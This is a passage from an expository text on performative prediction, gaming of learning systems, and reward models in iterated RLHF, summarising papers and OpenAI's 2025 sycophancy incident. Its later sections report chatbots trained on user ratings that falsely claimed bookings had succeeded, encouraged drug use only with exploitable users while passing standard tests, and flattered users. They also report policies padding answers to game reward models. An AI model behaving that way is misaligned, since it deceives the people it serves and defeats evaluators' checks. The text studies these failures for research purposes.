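One person can influence a learner that deals with them repeatedly. A regular customer might refuse a price they are willing to pay, so that the seller thinks demand is weak and lowers the price. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the learner react more slowly to make this strategy unprofitable.

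Let g be the value a person places today on one unit of benefit in the next round, and let the benefit in any round lie between 0 and 1. If the learner ignores each action for D rounds, the most that the person can gain by misleading it is

g^D / (1 − g),

which is the present value of the largest possible benefit in every round after the delay. Nobody would give up more than this now. For g = 0.9, the limit is about 0.1 with a delay of 44 rounds and 0.01 with a delay of 66. The learner then sees nearly best responses, and can use a method for short-sighted people as long as the method tolerates small errors.

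The delay also slows learning. The simplest design runs D copies of an algorithm in turn, which can multiply the total loss from learning by D. Haghtalab and colleagues find a better design for strategic classification. Its bound on this loss grows only with the fourth root of 1/(1 − g), so the bound doubles when people look 16 times as far ahead. The design assumes that the learner knows g.

The best-response formula is thus still approximately right for people who plan ahead, if the learner is slow enough. This is compatible with the case for a fast learner, because Haghtalab and colleagues measure success against the equilibrium in which the learner leads, and Zrnic and colleagues show that the learner can sometimes do better by following.

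### When one person's gaming affects another's

Families can cheaply game the school model that counts the books at home, because books are cheap, but if every family buys them, the price rises. *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) adds such effects to the usual formula, so that each person weighs the benefit of a higher score against their own cost and a further cost that depends on what others do. That further cost may be a risk instead of a price. A university may not notice a few applicants who falsely claim to be top of their class, but many such claims could prompt an audit.

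A person's best response now depends on everyone else's, so the population has to reach a Nash equilibrium after the institution publishes its rule, and there may be more than one. Suppose two families each gain 1 per unit of books, buying m units costs m²/2, and each family also pays a surcharge of s times the product of their purchases. With s = ½, both buy ⅔ of a unit. With s = 2, there are three equilibria: both buy ⅓, or either family buys 1 and the other buys nothing. The same rule can then produce different data, so there is no distribution map until something determines which equilibrium occurs.

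Hossain and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique and easy to compute if the direct cost grows with the square of the change, any two people impose the same cost on each other, and the total cost imposed by others is smooth and convex. Under these conditions each model again leads to one distribution, and an institution that knows both kinds of cost in advance can learn a good rule from samples, even if the number of applicants varies.

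These effects also make small trials less reliable. In the example with s = ½, a family that faced the rule alone would buy a full unit, so a trial on isolated families would overestimate the response by 50%. Running the trial for longer wouldn't correct this, but running it on whole towns might.

### Longer trials for causes and for power

Slow adjustment can distort the results of experiments that identify causes, though it doesn't make a model that uses only causes less accurate. Suppose a lender follows Shavit and colleagues' procedure of rewarding one feature at a time, and people close half the gap each round. The lender rewards savings first and then phone-bill payments, which don't affect repayment. Half of the first round's gain in repayment remains in the second round, so the lender credits it to the phone-bill payments and gives them half as much weight as savings. The lender could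 avoid this error by waiting between rounds until repayment returned to its starting level, or by testing the two rules on separate groups at the same time.

Performative power also depends on when someone measures it. The coin's lender could move repayment by 0.15 on average, but if people respond slowly, it moves repayment by only 0.075 in the first round. When the effect builds up over time, a short experiment can still give a lower bound on long-run power, but a limit on steering that relies on such an experiment may be too loose. Suppose a regulator forbids any change of model that moves repayment by more than one percentage point, and checks after one round. The lender could switch from the stable model to the optimal one, because the regulator would find a change of 0.8 points, about half of the eventual 1.7.

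## Reward models retrained on outputs they helped produce

A lender has to wait to see how borrowers respond to its scores, but a developer who trains a language model to score well on a reward model causes much of the response directly, because the training changes the outputs. Suppose at first that raters judge honestly and by fixed standards. Their choice between two given outputs doesn't depend on the reward model, so rounds of comparisons differ only in which outputs the raters see.

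This kind of training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In its simplest form, the developer collects raters' comparisons of the policy's outputs once. As training moves the policy away from those outputs, the reward model becomes less accurate. Its scores keep rising while the quality of the outputs stagnates or falls, a problem known as over-optimisation. For example, if raters tended to prefer the longer of two answers, a policy can raise its score by padding its answers. Iterated RLHF repeats the whole procedure with comparisons of the current policy's outputs.

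### The policy in the applicant's place

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes this procedure as performative prediction, and more specifically as a version of strategic classification. Here θ is the reward model, and D(θ) is the distribution of requests and outputs that results from training a policy on it. The loss measures how badly the reward model predicts the raters' choices under the Bradley-Terry formula. A reward model is stable if refitting it to comparisons of outputs from the policy trained on it returns the same reward model.

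The policy takes the place of the loan applicant, and the penalty for moving away from its starting point acts as the cost of changing features. Let π₀(y) be the probability of output y before training, s(y) its score and τ the weight of the penalty. The policy with the highest average score, net of the penalty, is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(s(y)/τ).

This is the counterpart of x′ = x − εθ in the credit simulation. When τ is small, change is penalized only lightly and the response is strong. Unlike a lender, the developer can observe this response before anyone uses the model, by training the policy and sampling its outputs. The developer still needs raters to judge those outputs.

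If the retraining theorem's conditions held, each round would shrink the distance to a single stable reward model by at least a fixed factor (linear convergence). Wolf and colleagues say nothing guarantees this convergence here. A small change in the reward model can lead to a very different policy, so the distribution map is generally not ε-sensitive.

According to the formula for π, a small change in reward can change the policy abruptly. Suppose two outputs are equally likely at first and the reward model scores one 0.001 points higher. If τ = 1, the trained policy chooses the higher-scoring output barely more than half the time. If τ = 0.0001, the value in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, a fully trained policy chooses it 99.995% of the time. If the next reward model scored the other output 0.001 points higher, the policy would switch almost completely. The penalty still limits how sensitive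 the policy is to the rewards, but the limit is far too high for the theorem to apply. Real policies change less abruptly because developers stop training long before the policy matches the formula.

The loss also isn't strongly convex unless the developer adds a penalty, because adding the same number to every score leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. Where the theorem doesn't apply, developers have to test experimentally whether retraining works.

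### Four rounds with a simulated rater

Wolf and colleagues used a policy with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 or 160 million. A fixed reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human raters. Its greater size simulated the gap between human judgement and the reward models that developers train to approximate it.

1. The latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the large model chose between them.
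2. The researchers fitted a new small reward model to the choices.
3. They trained a policy on this reward model for 6,000 steps.

They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for every setting except one, which had four. They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. The divergence is given here in nats, units of information based on natural logarithms.

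In the first round, policies that moved further than about 200 nats did so badly that the large model's average score fell below zero. By the fourth round, policies that had started afresh kept a positive score even at such distances. The researchers also varied what they carried over from one round to the next:

| Carried over | Option | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Latest 1,000 only | Large improvement on the first round |
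| | Sample from all rounds, same total number | Slightly better than the latest only |
| | All rounds pooled | Best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| Reward models | Average of their scores or of their weights | Little or no gain over the latest one at 70 million parameters |
| | Average or lowest of their scores, with larger reward models | Close to pooling by the fourth round |
| Policy | None: restart from the original model | Most reliable |
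| | Start part of the way towards the last policy | Steady improvement, but no recovery in the worst runs |
| | Continue from the last policy | No recovery after over-optimising in round two |

Gains became smaller after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four in every setting.

The first row shows that new comparisons help even when their number stays the same, because they concern the outputs the policy now produces. Pooling also gives the reward model four times as much data by the last round. Since a mixed sample of constant size did only slightly better than the latest data alone, most of pooling's advantage probably came from having more data. Wolf and colleagues don't report a run with all 4,000 comparisons collected at the start, which would show how much of the total improvement depended on collecting them over several rounds.

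The results for restarting fit the earlier distinction between populations with and without a memory. A policy retrained from the original model depends only on the current reward model, as the basic framework assumes. If training instead continues from the last round's policy, the new policy also depends on every earlier reward model, and its movements away from the original model add up. However, restarting discards whatever the last policy had learned.

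The large model both supplied the comparisons and graded the final policies, so its ratings were correct by definition. The experiment therefore shows that retraining can bring a reward model closer to its raters, but not what happens when the raters are wrong. It also used models far smaller than commercial ones.

### Why fixed raters still call for new reward models

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a reward model generally can't represent the raters' standards exactly. If it could, a single large and varied set of comparisons would be enough to learn them. Instead, the best approximation depends on which outputs the raters compare, and even unlimited comparisons of the original model's outputs may lead to the wrong policy.

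Suppose that each extra word improves an answer by 0.01 points up to 200 words and worsens it by 0.01 points after that, but the reward model can only give a fixed number of points per word. The original policy writes 50 to 150 words. Longer answers are always better in this range, so the reward model gives +0.01 per word, and training drives the policy to the maximum length, say 400 words. When raters compare answers close to 400 words long, they always prefer the shorter one. A reward model fitted only to these new comparisons gives −0.01 per word, and the next policy writes as little as possible. With repeated retraining, the policy alternates between very long and very short answers, although the raters' preferences never change. A reward model that could represent a peak would lead the policy to write 200 words.

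New comparisons cost money and time. Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old ones, giving each pair of answers a and b the weight

π(a)π(b) / (π₀(a)π₀(b)),

where π is the current policy and π₀ the one that wrote the answers. If the current policy is four times as likely to write a and half as likely to write b, the pair counts double. The weighted loss estimates what the loss would be on the current policy's outputs, without further ratings. Recomputing the reward model after every small change in the policy would take too much computation, so they do it in stages. In their tests on summaries and chatbot answers, the method did better than standard RLHF.

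Reweighting works poorly when the two policies differ a lot, because a few pairs then get very large weights. In the example, the original policy wrote nothing longer than 150 words, so no weighting of its answers could show that quality falls beyond 200 words. The theoretical paper *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) finds that comparisons of outputs closer to the policy's own can reduce the reward model's mismatch, but it gives no rule for how many to collect.

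### Reward models that are stable and wrong

The mapping onto performative prediction has two consequences that Wolf and colleagues don't discuss. First, if the available reward models include the raters' true scoring rule, that rule is stable, because it fits best whichever outputs the raters compare. But a reward model that is wrong only about outputs its policy never produces may also be stable.

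Suppose a policy can answer a request briefly, answer it in detail, or point out a mistake in it. Under the raters' standards, these responses are worth 0, 1 and 2 points. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the third −5. If all three were equally likely before training and τ = 0.5, the trained policy answers briefly 12% of the time and in detail 88% of the time. When raters compare these two answers, they prefer the detailed one 73% of the time, as the reward model predicts.

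The policy would do better if it pointed out the mistake, but it does so in only about one in 185,000 answers. About one pair in 92,000 would include such an answer, so with 1,000 comparisons per round the developer would wait about 90 rounds to see one. Language models give every output some probability, so unlimited data would expose the error. But with any realistic number of comparisons, the reward model looks stable and its predictions look accurate.

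Overrated answers may also go uncorrected. If the reward model greatly overrated a bad answer, the policy would give it almost every time. Raters would then mostly compare the bad answer with itself, and those comparisons would provide no information about how it ranks against others.

A developer can avoid either error in this example by having raters compare the policy's answers with those of the original model, which gives each answer a third of the time. Pooling has a similar effect because it keeps the first round's comparisons. Neither precaution helps with good answers that the original model almost never gives. Retraining had the same limit with borrowers, since it could only reveal the effects of features that people had tried to change.

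### A low loss without good answers

The other consequence concerns the performative optimum. The loss on a comparison is −ln p, where p is the probability the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. Two reward models may lead to different policies.

- With the first, the policy writes pairs of answers on which 90% of raters agree, but the reward model predicts only 75% agreement. Its average loss is −0.9 ln 0.75 − 0.1 ln 0.25, or 0.40 nats.
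- With the second, the policy writes pairs that split raters 60 to 40, and the reward model predicts this split perfectly. Its average loss is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4, or 0.67 nats.

The miscalibrated reward model has the lower performative risk because the outputs it helps produce are easy to judge. The exaggerating lender in the coin example also had the lower performative risk.

A reward model can have a low loss because the outputs are easy to compare, even if many of them are bad. If a policy always wrote equally excellent answers, raters would split evenly, and a reward model that predicted this correctly would have a loss of 0.69 nats, the highest possible for a calibrated model. If the policy instead wrote excellent answers half the time and terrible ones otherwise, many comparisons would be easy and the loss would fall. Ordinary retraining doesn't search for the reward model with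 the lowest loss on the outputs it leads to, but a developer who chooses between reward models by that loss could favor one that leads to worse answers. Wolf and colleagues avoid this problem by grading the policies' answers instead.

### Training the policy to allow for the next reward model

The policy can also be trained to account for how its outputs will change the reward model. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) treats the policy as the leader in a Stackelberg game and the reward model as the follower, which refits to the policy's outputs. Standard training treats the current reward model as fixed. The paper shows that a policy trained to account for the refit would maximise the current score plus a steering term, which measures how producing an output changes the next reward model.

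The exact term takes too much computation for large models. In a simpler version, each output receives a correction of

−(score − true worth) × g,

where g measures how strongly the output's score reacts to changes in the reward model's parameters. Suppose answer A scores 5 but is worth 2, while answer B scores 4 and is worth 4. Standard training favours A. If g = 0.5, A drops to 3.5 and B stays at 4, so training favours B.

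An answer's true worth is unknown in practice, so Gauthier, Bach and Jordan estimate the correction from the last two reward models. If refitting has just lowered an answer's score, they assume the score was too high and subtract more.

They tested the method on 817 questions from a test of truthfulness, using a policy of about a billion parameters and another language model in place of the raters. The version that estimates the correction beat standard iterated training on 242 questions, lost on 201 and tied on 374, a small advantage (one-sided p = 0.029). A version that queried the simulated rater about each candidate answer won on 440 questions and lost on 256, but the standard method did not have this help in choosing answers.

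Gauthier, Bach and Jordan use "alignment collapse" to describe the failure of standard training, in which refitting the reward model reinforces the errors that raise the policy's reward. This seems to contradict Wolf and colleagues, who found that over-optimisation became weaker with each round. Differences in set-up explain at least part of the disagreement. In small simulations, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan found collapse most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality, as in the example with answer length, and larger reward models improved standard training. Their main simulation also kept only the 50 most recent examples, whereas Wolf and colleagues got their best results when they kept all the data. A developer with a capable reward model and all past comparisons may therefore have less need for foresight.

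### Raters who want to sway the policy

The discussion so far has assumed that raters are honest, but a rater who cares about what the policy will do may answer strategically. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show this in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using two raters and a method that chooses the policy with the highest total score across them.

Suppose the policy chooses between answers A and B, which differ in two features, detail and humour. Rater 1 cares only about detail and rater 2 only about humour.

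| Answer | Detail | Humour | Worth to rater 1 | Worth to rater 2 | Rater 1's false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| B | ¾ | 0 | ¾ | 0 | ¾ |

If both raters are honest, A wins with a total of 1 against ¾. If rater 1 instead makes every comparison as if humour were as bad as detail is good, the estimated worth of A to rater 1 falls to ½ − ½ = 0, and B wins with a total of ¾ against ½. Rater 1's true score rises from ½ to ¾, rater 2 gets 0, and the true total falls from 1 to ¾. The same lie works against a method that maximises the score of the worst-off rater, if rater 2 cares about both features equally.

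The damage can be much greater. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one of many raters pretends to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. The policy then switches to an answer that this rater slightly prefers but that is nearly worthless to everyone.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any method that always makes honesty each rater's best strategy can do no better in the worst case than 1/k of the highest achievable average, where k is the number of raters. They prove this by turning the problem into an election and applying a theorem by Gibbard and Satterthwaite. Under that theorem, a voting rule that has three or more options and never rewards lying must either follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options.

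Suppose the method follows one of ten raters. That rater's favourite answer is worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, while another answer is worth nearly 1 to all ten. The method picks the favourite, so the average value across the ten raters is about 0.1 instead of nearly 1. Choosing the rater at random doesn't improve the worst case.

Stronger assumptions allow a compromise. The proposed method estimates how much weight each rater gives to each feature and uses the median weight instead of adding the raters' scores. If three raters give humour weights of 0, 0.2 and 1, the median is 0.2. If the third rater pretends their weight is 10, the average rises from 0.4 to 3.4, but the median stays the same. To allow for errors in the estimates, the method chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible weights.

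Because of these errors, raters may still gain a little by lying. The bound on that gain halves when each rater makes four times as many comparisons. The policy approaches the best one as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow, but more raters also make estimation harder. A developer who doubles the number of raters needs about four times as many comparisons from each to keep the estimation part of the error bound from growing.

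The guarantee assumes that the features are known, that each rater's score is a weighted sum of them, and that the policy can adjust each feature without affecting the others. The choice between A and B violates the last condition, since the answer with more detail has no humour. The results are theoretical and don't show how often raters lie. Someone who wants a chatbot to favour their political views has more reason to lie than someone paid to compare summaries, who may have little.

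Strategic raters respond to how the developer will use their ratings, like the listener who skips songs to influence later recommendations. Their incentives therefore change if the developer takes the median of the ratings instead of the total, even if the reward model in use stays the same.

### Feedback that rewards the wrong answers

Honest feedback can also be a poor guide to quality. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, a reward model that predicts their ratings perfectly will reward flattery. The model is stable, and more feedback of the same kind won't correct it.

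*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied an extreme version of this problem with simulated users. In each round, a chatbot talked to the users, received positive or negative ratings, and trained directly on those ratings without a separate reward model. Most of the experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open, safety-trained model that had behaved well in almost all of these settings before it was trained on the ratings.

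The conversations covered emotional support, travel bookings, advice on risky choices, and politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking task, for example, an error stopped the chatbot from making the booking. Users couldn't see the error and gave poor ratings if the chatbot mentioned it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

In the emotional-support task, the researchers then made only a few users "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful replies such as encouragement to use drugs. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. At that rate, a reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no gameable users. This chatbot scored no differently from the original model on standard tests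 of flattery and toxicity, because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour.

Remedies helped only partly. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's results on standard tests. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often worked better. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

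Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated feedback isn't representative of real users, and that the advice task is especially unrealistic. They argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of users would give such feedback. They also cite a study of real people by Wen and others from the same year, in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators on factual and coding questions. Paid raters are harder to exploit individually than users, because a policy usually has no information about who will judge its output, whereas users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation.

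A few months later, a commercial product showed a milder form of the problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions two days later and began to withdraw the update on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

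The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

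In OpenAI's tests before the release, the standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. That response was weak evidence because, unlike the experts' judgment, it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, namely whether people liked the replies.

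This account comes from OpenAI, which presents the causes as likely rather than proven. OpenAI also doesn't say that it trained a later reward model on ratings of the sycophantic replies, so the incident is better evidence that flawed feedback is dangerous than that a feedback loop grows over several rounds. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user tests look good.

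## Reward models when people's preferences shift with the model

OpenAI began to withdraw the sycophantic version of GPT-4o three days after completing its release. If that version had stayed in use for years, people might have grown used to flattery and started to rate plainer answers lower. Collecting new comparisons can reduce over-optimisation if raters' standards stay fixed, but if the policy changes those standards, the new comparisons may favour whatever it has led people to like.

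### Choices, retraining and drift

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) model this process in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. Let πₜ(y) be the fraction of the policy's outputs in round t that are y. Each output has a feature vector x(y), scaled to length 1, that describes traits such as tone or topic. A single vector uₜ represents the whole population's preferences, and people score an output by the inner product sₜ(y) = uₜ · x(y). Each round has three steps.

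1. People see a set of outputs from the policy and pick one. The chance of picking y is proportional to e^(σsₜ(y)), where σ is the sharpness of their choices. With two outputs and σ = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.
2. The developer retrains the policy on a mixture. A share η of the data consists of the outputs people picked, and the rest comes from a fixed reference collection with distribution π_ref. The new policy is πₜ₊₁(y) = (1 − η)π_ref(y) + ηπₜ(y)H(y), where H(y) is the factor by which people's choices raise or lower the share of y. When the sets are very large, H(y) is e^(σsₜ(y)) divided by the average of that quantity over the policy's outputs.
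3. Preferences move towards what the new policy produces: uₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)uₜ + δ × (average features of the new policy's outputs). The drift rate δ lies between 0 and 1.

Although this setup has no separate reward model, with large sets and no reference data (η = 1), step 2 reduces to πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) · e^(σsₜ(y)). This is the formula for a policy trained on a reward model, with τ = 1/σ and the previous policy as the starting point. The setup therefore also describes iterated RLHF with a reward model that always matches people's current preferences exactly, so errors in the reward model can't cause any of the problems that arise in it.

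Without reference data, outputs with higher scores gain share in every round, so a mixture can last only if everything in it has the same score. Wei and colleagues prove that any single output is a possible end point, where the policy produces only that output and people's preferences match its features. If no other output has the same features, the end point is also attracting. Once the output's share and people's preferences are close enough to their values at the end point, the shares of all other outputs shrink toward zero at a geometric rate. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in".

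### An output that loses although people prefer it

Drift can change the winner, as in this example with invented figures that are not from the paper. Suppose there are only two outputs, A and B, with features (1, 0) and (0, 1). People choose from large sets with sharpness 1, the drift rate is 0.5, and the developer uses no reference data. A makes up 10% of the supply at first, and people slightly prefer it, by 0.52 to 0.48.

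In the first round, people's choices multiply the odds of A by e^0.04, or about 1.04, which barely changes its share. Preferences then move halfway towards the supply, which is almost 90% B, so the preference for A falls from 0.52 to ½ × 0.52 + ½ × 0.104 ≈ 0.31.

| Round | A's share of outputs | Preference for A | Preference for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 10.4% | 0.31 | 0.69 |
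| 2 | 7.4% | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 4.1% | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.8% | 0.04 | 0.96 |

If preferences had stayed at 0.52 to 0.48, the odds of A would have grown by 4% every round, and A would have passed half of the supply after 55 rounds and 90% after 110. With drift, B comes to dominate instead. From round 3 the example meets the conditions of the lock-in theorem, so A's share falls by at least a third per round.

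A still loses when preferences drift more slowly. At a drift rate of 0.01, preferences tip towards B after five rounds, before A has gained much more than one percentage point. At the original rate of 0.5, A loses even if people start out valuing nothing else (1 to 0), although its share first rises to 28%.

The average score people give the outputs they receive rises from 0.48 to 0.95 in five rounds. The whole gain comes from the change in their preferences, since the outputs score 0.48 throughout when judged by the original ones. A developer who tracked satisfaction would count the rise as a success.

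### What reference data can do

Reference data keep every output they contain in circulation. Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough of them, there is a single equilibrium, which the policy and people's preferences approach from any starting point. Their condition is

η(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, where L_p = 2e^(2σ)(2 + e^(2σ)) and L_w = 2σe^(4σ).

L_p limits how much people's choices can magnify a difference between two policies, and L_w limits how much a difference in preferences can change the outputs people pick. As in the retraining theorem, the condition ensures that each round brings any two starting points closer together. The condition doesn't include the drift rate, because slower drift delays the final outcome but preferences still end up wherever the supply settles.

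The condition is very strict. With σ = 1, L_p is about 139 and L_w about 109, so η must be below 0.0028 and reference data must make up more than 99.7% of the training set. However, the condition is only sufficient, and a much smaller share of reference data may be enough. In the two-output example, if an evenly split reference collection makes up at least a third of the training data, outputs and preferences become evenly split from any starting point. If it makes up only a tenth, two end points remain, and in each of them one output has more than 90% of the supply.

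The developer also chooses the reference data, which determines where people's preferences settle. Suppose reference data make up half of the training set, and 90% of them are examples of A. The supply then settles at 94% A, and preferences settle at 0.94 for A and 0.06 for B. If 90% are examples of B instead, the figures for A and B are swapped. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their method is neutral about which attributes it preserves, and that someone could use it to filter out particular content.

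### Experiments with simulated preferences

Wei and colleagues tested these results on image and text generators. In the main experiment, an image generator produced 10,000 pictures per round in ten classes, including aeroplanes, cats and frogs. They used a formula to select 5,000 of the pictures, then retrained the generator either on selected pictures alone or on a mixture of selected and real ones. A classifier measured the features. Step 1 simulated people's choices and step 3 simulated the drift in their preferences, so no people took part. Choices were much sharper than in the example above (σ = 5), and the drift rate was 0.01.

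| Generator | Initial preference | Reference data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main image generator, 20 rounds | Aeroplanes only | None | Aeroplanes rise from about 10% to over 95% |
| | Cats only | None | Cats take over instead |
| | Aeroplanes only | 50% | Aeroplanes level off at around 50% |
| | Either | 90% | All classes stay close to 10% |
| Second image generator, 10 rounds | Aeroplanes only | None | Aeroplanes reach 58–59% in three runs |
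| GPT-2, a small language model, on news, 10 rounds | Sport only | None | Sport exceeds 90% |

These runs are far outside the range the theorem covers. With σ = 5, the theorem would allow about one chosen output in ten billion training examples, but the run with 90% reference data used one in ten. The classes stayed balanced anyway, which is evidence that the condition requires far more reference data than necessary.

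The experiments provide less evidence about drift. At a rate of 0.01, at least 82% of the initial preference remains after 20 rounds. The main generator also began with roughly equal shares of each class and a formula that assigned value to only one of them, so that class would have won even with fixed preferences. Wei and colleagues attribute the differences between runs to the amount of reference data, not to changes in preferences. When they raised the drift rate to 0.3, the shift to aeroplanes was slower at first, because preferences moved towards the still balanced supply, and then sped up again. None of the runs tested the case in which people prefer an output but it starts with a small share and loses.

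The researchers also designed reference collections to protect rare classes at low cost, aiming to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each at 8% or more of the pictures. A collection weighted towards these classes achieved this with 33% reference data, while an evenly mixed one failed with 50%. The even mixture succeeded with 80%, but cost about 50% more than the weighted one. On news texts, world news reached 14%, just short of the 15% target, even though the researchers had adjusted the calculation for GPT-2's tendency to reproduce its training mixture badly.

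### How steady are people's judgements?

Whether this happens outside a simulation depends on how people's judgements change, and they change even without a model's influence. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of these came up twice in every session, in varying order, to check whether people answered them consistently.

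The analysis covers 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Simple models fitted to the same person's answers in two different sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart in time, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

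Keswani and colleagues classified 153 participants as unstable on both measures and 147 as stable on both. They divided people at the median of each measure, which makes about half of them unstable on each measure by definition, so these counts don't show how common instability is. Bradley-Terry models trained separately for each participant had an average error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable one. For a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 points.

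Part of this difference is unavoidable, since nobody can predict a person who answers the same question at random. But predictions for the unstable group also got worse with time after training. This happened for models trained on the first, third and fourth sessions, and the result for the second was borderline (p = 0.06). Random answers alone would make predictions equally bad at all times, so some of these people were probably changing how they decided.

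Some participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been tired, in which case a developer should prefer their earlier answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone and should also collect people's reasons.

The study involved no deployed model, so it isn't evidence that models change moral views, but it does show that a test of such influence has to account for answers that vary on their own. If a rater departs from their usual answer one time in ten, two rounds of identical comparisons will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), even though the rater's views haven't changed. A developer who attributed every changed answer to the model would greatly overestimate its influence.

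### Training raters to fit the reward model

A developer can also deliberately change how raters judge. Every reward-learning method assumes some rule by which people turn what they value into choices, and if people follow a different rule, the method gets their values wrong. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people follow the assumed rule instead of correcting the method.

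Participants compared short routes of a delivery vehicle on a grid. Everyone learned the same scoring system, in which each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1 and reaching the destination adds 50. People can still compare two routes by different rules, such as the points collected so far or the quality of the decisions. A route that picks up a coin but leads away from the destination may beat a direct route under the first rule, but the direct route wins under the second. The researchers tried three ways of moving people towards one rule or the other.

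| Method | Participants per group | Did choices move towards the intended rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant figure for each route | 39–43 | Yes, for both rules |
| Teach people the rule | 10 | Yes, for both rules |
| Teach the rule, then switch to a different game | 10 | Only for points collected |
| Change the wording of the question | 9 | Clearly only for points collected |

The wording test replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about either immediate outcomes or better decision-making. Even this small change had an effect, though the groups were tiny. The researchers suspect that the decision-making rule failed to carry over to the new game because people got tired working it out. In the control groups, people's choices already fitted that rule fairly well.

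The method is a form of steering, but there is a good case for it here. The researchers had taught everyone the true scoring system, so they could check whether the learned rewards led a vehicle to drive well. In most conditions, the learned rewards did so more often than in the control group. But people who learned to count points collected produced rewards that led to worse driving, even though their choices fitted the assumed rule better. With language models, nobody has a true score to check against, so a developer who trained raters until the reward model's loss fell wouldn't know whether the learned rewards would lead to better or worse behavior.

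Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues influenced people through instructions, displayed figures and questions rather than through the outputs of a deployed model. They meant to change how people expressed their preferences, not what they valued. They also cite studies by Treiman and others in which people changed their answers because they believed that a system would learn from them. Those changes were responses to the training procedure, like the strategic ratings discussed earlier.

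As evidence that a model itself can influence people, Wei and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and others, in which writing with an opinionated AI assistant shifted people's own views on the topic. The experiment on X described earlier provides evidence from a live product, where switching to the algorithmic feed made users' opinions more conservative. Neither experiment tested what happens when a developer retrains a model on the changed judgements and people then respond to the new version, so the long-run lock-in that Wei and colleagues describe is still a prediction.

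### A good fit to whose judgements?

The distribution map can represent all of these changes. If deploying a reward model eventually leads raters to prefer flattery, then D(θ) contains comparisons in which flattery wins. A map with memory can describe a change that builds up slowly. But the framework has no variable for what people value. Its loss measures only how well the reward model predicts people's judgements, regardless of what led to them.

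Suppose that using one language model helps people learn to spot weak arguments, and using another gets them used to flattery. Raters' preferences change in both cases, and retraining can produce a stable reward model with a low loss in either. Nothing in the formulas distinguishes the two cases. The structural approach from economics doesn't help either, because it predicts people's responses from preferences that it assumes a policy leaves unchanged.

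*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, as something an AI system's actions can change. A person can judge the same action good in one state and bad in another, so a developer has to decide which state's judgment to use.

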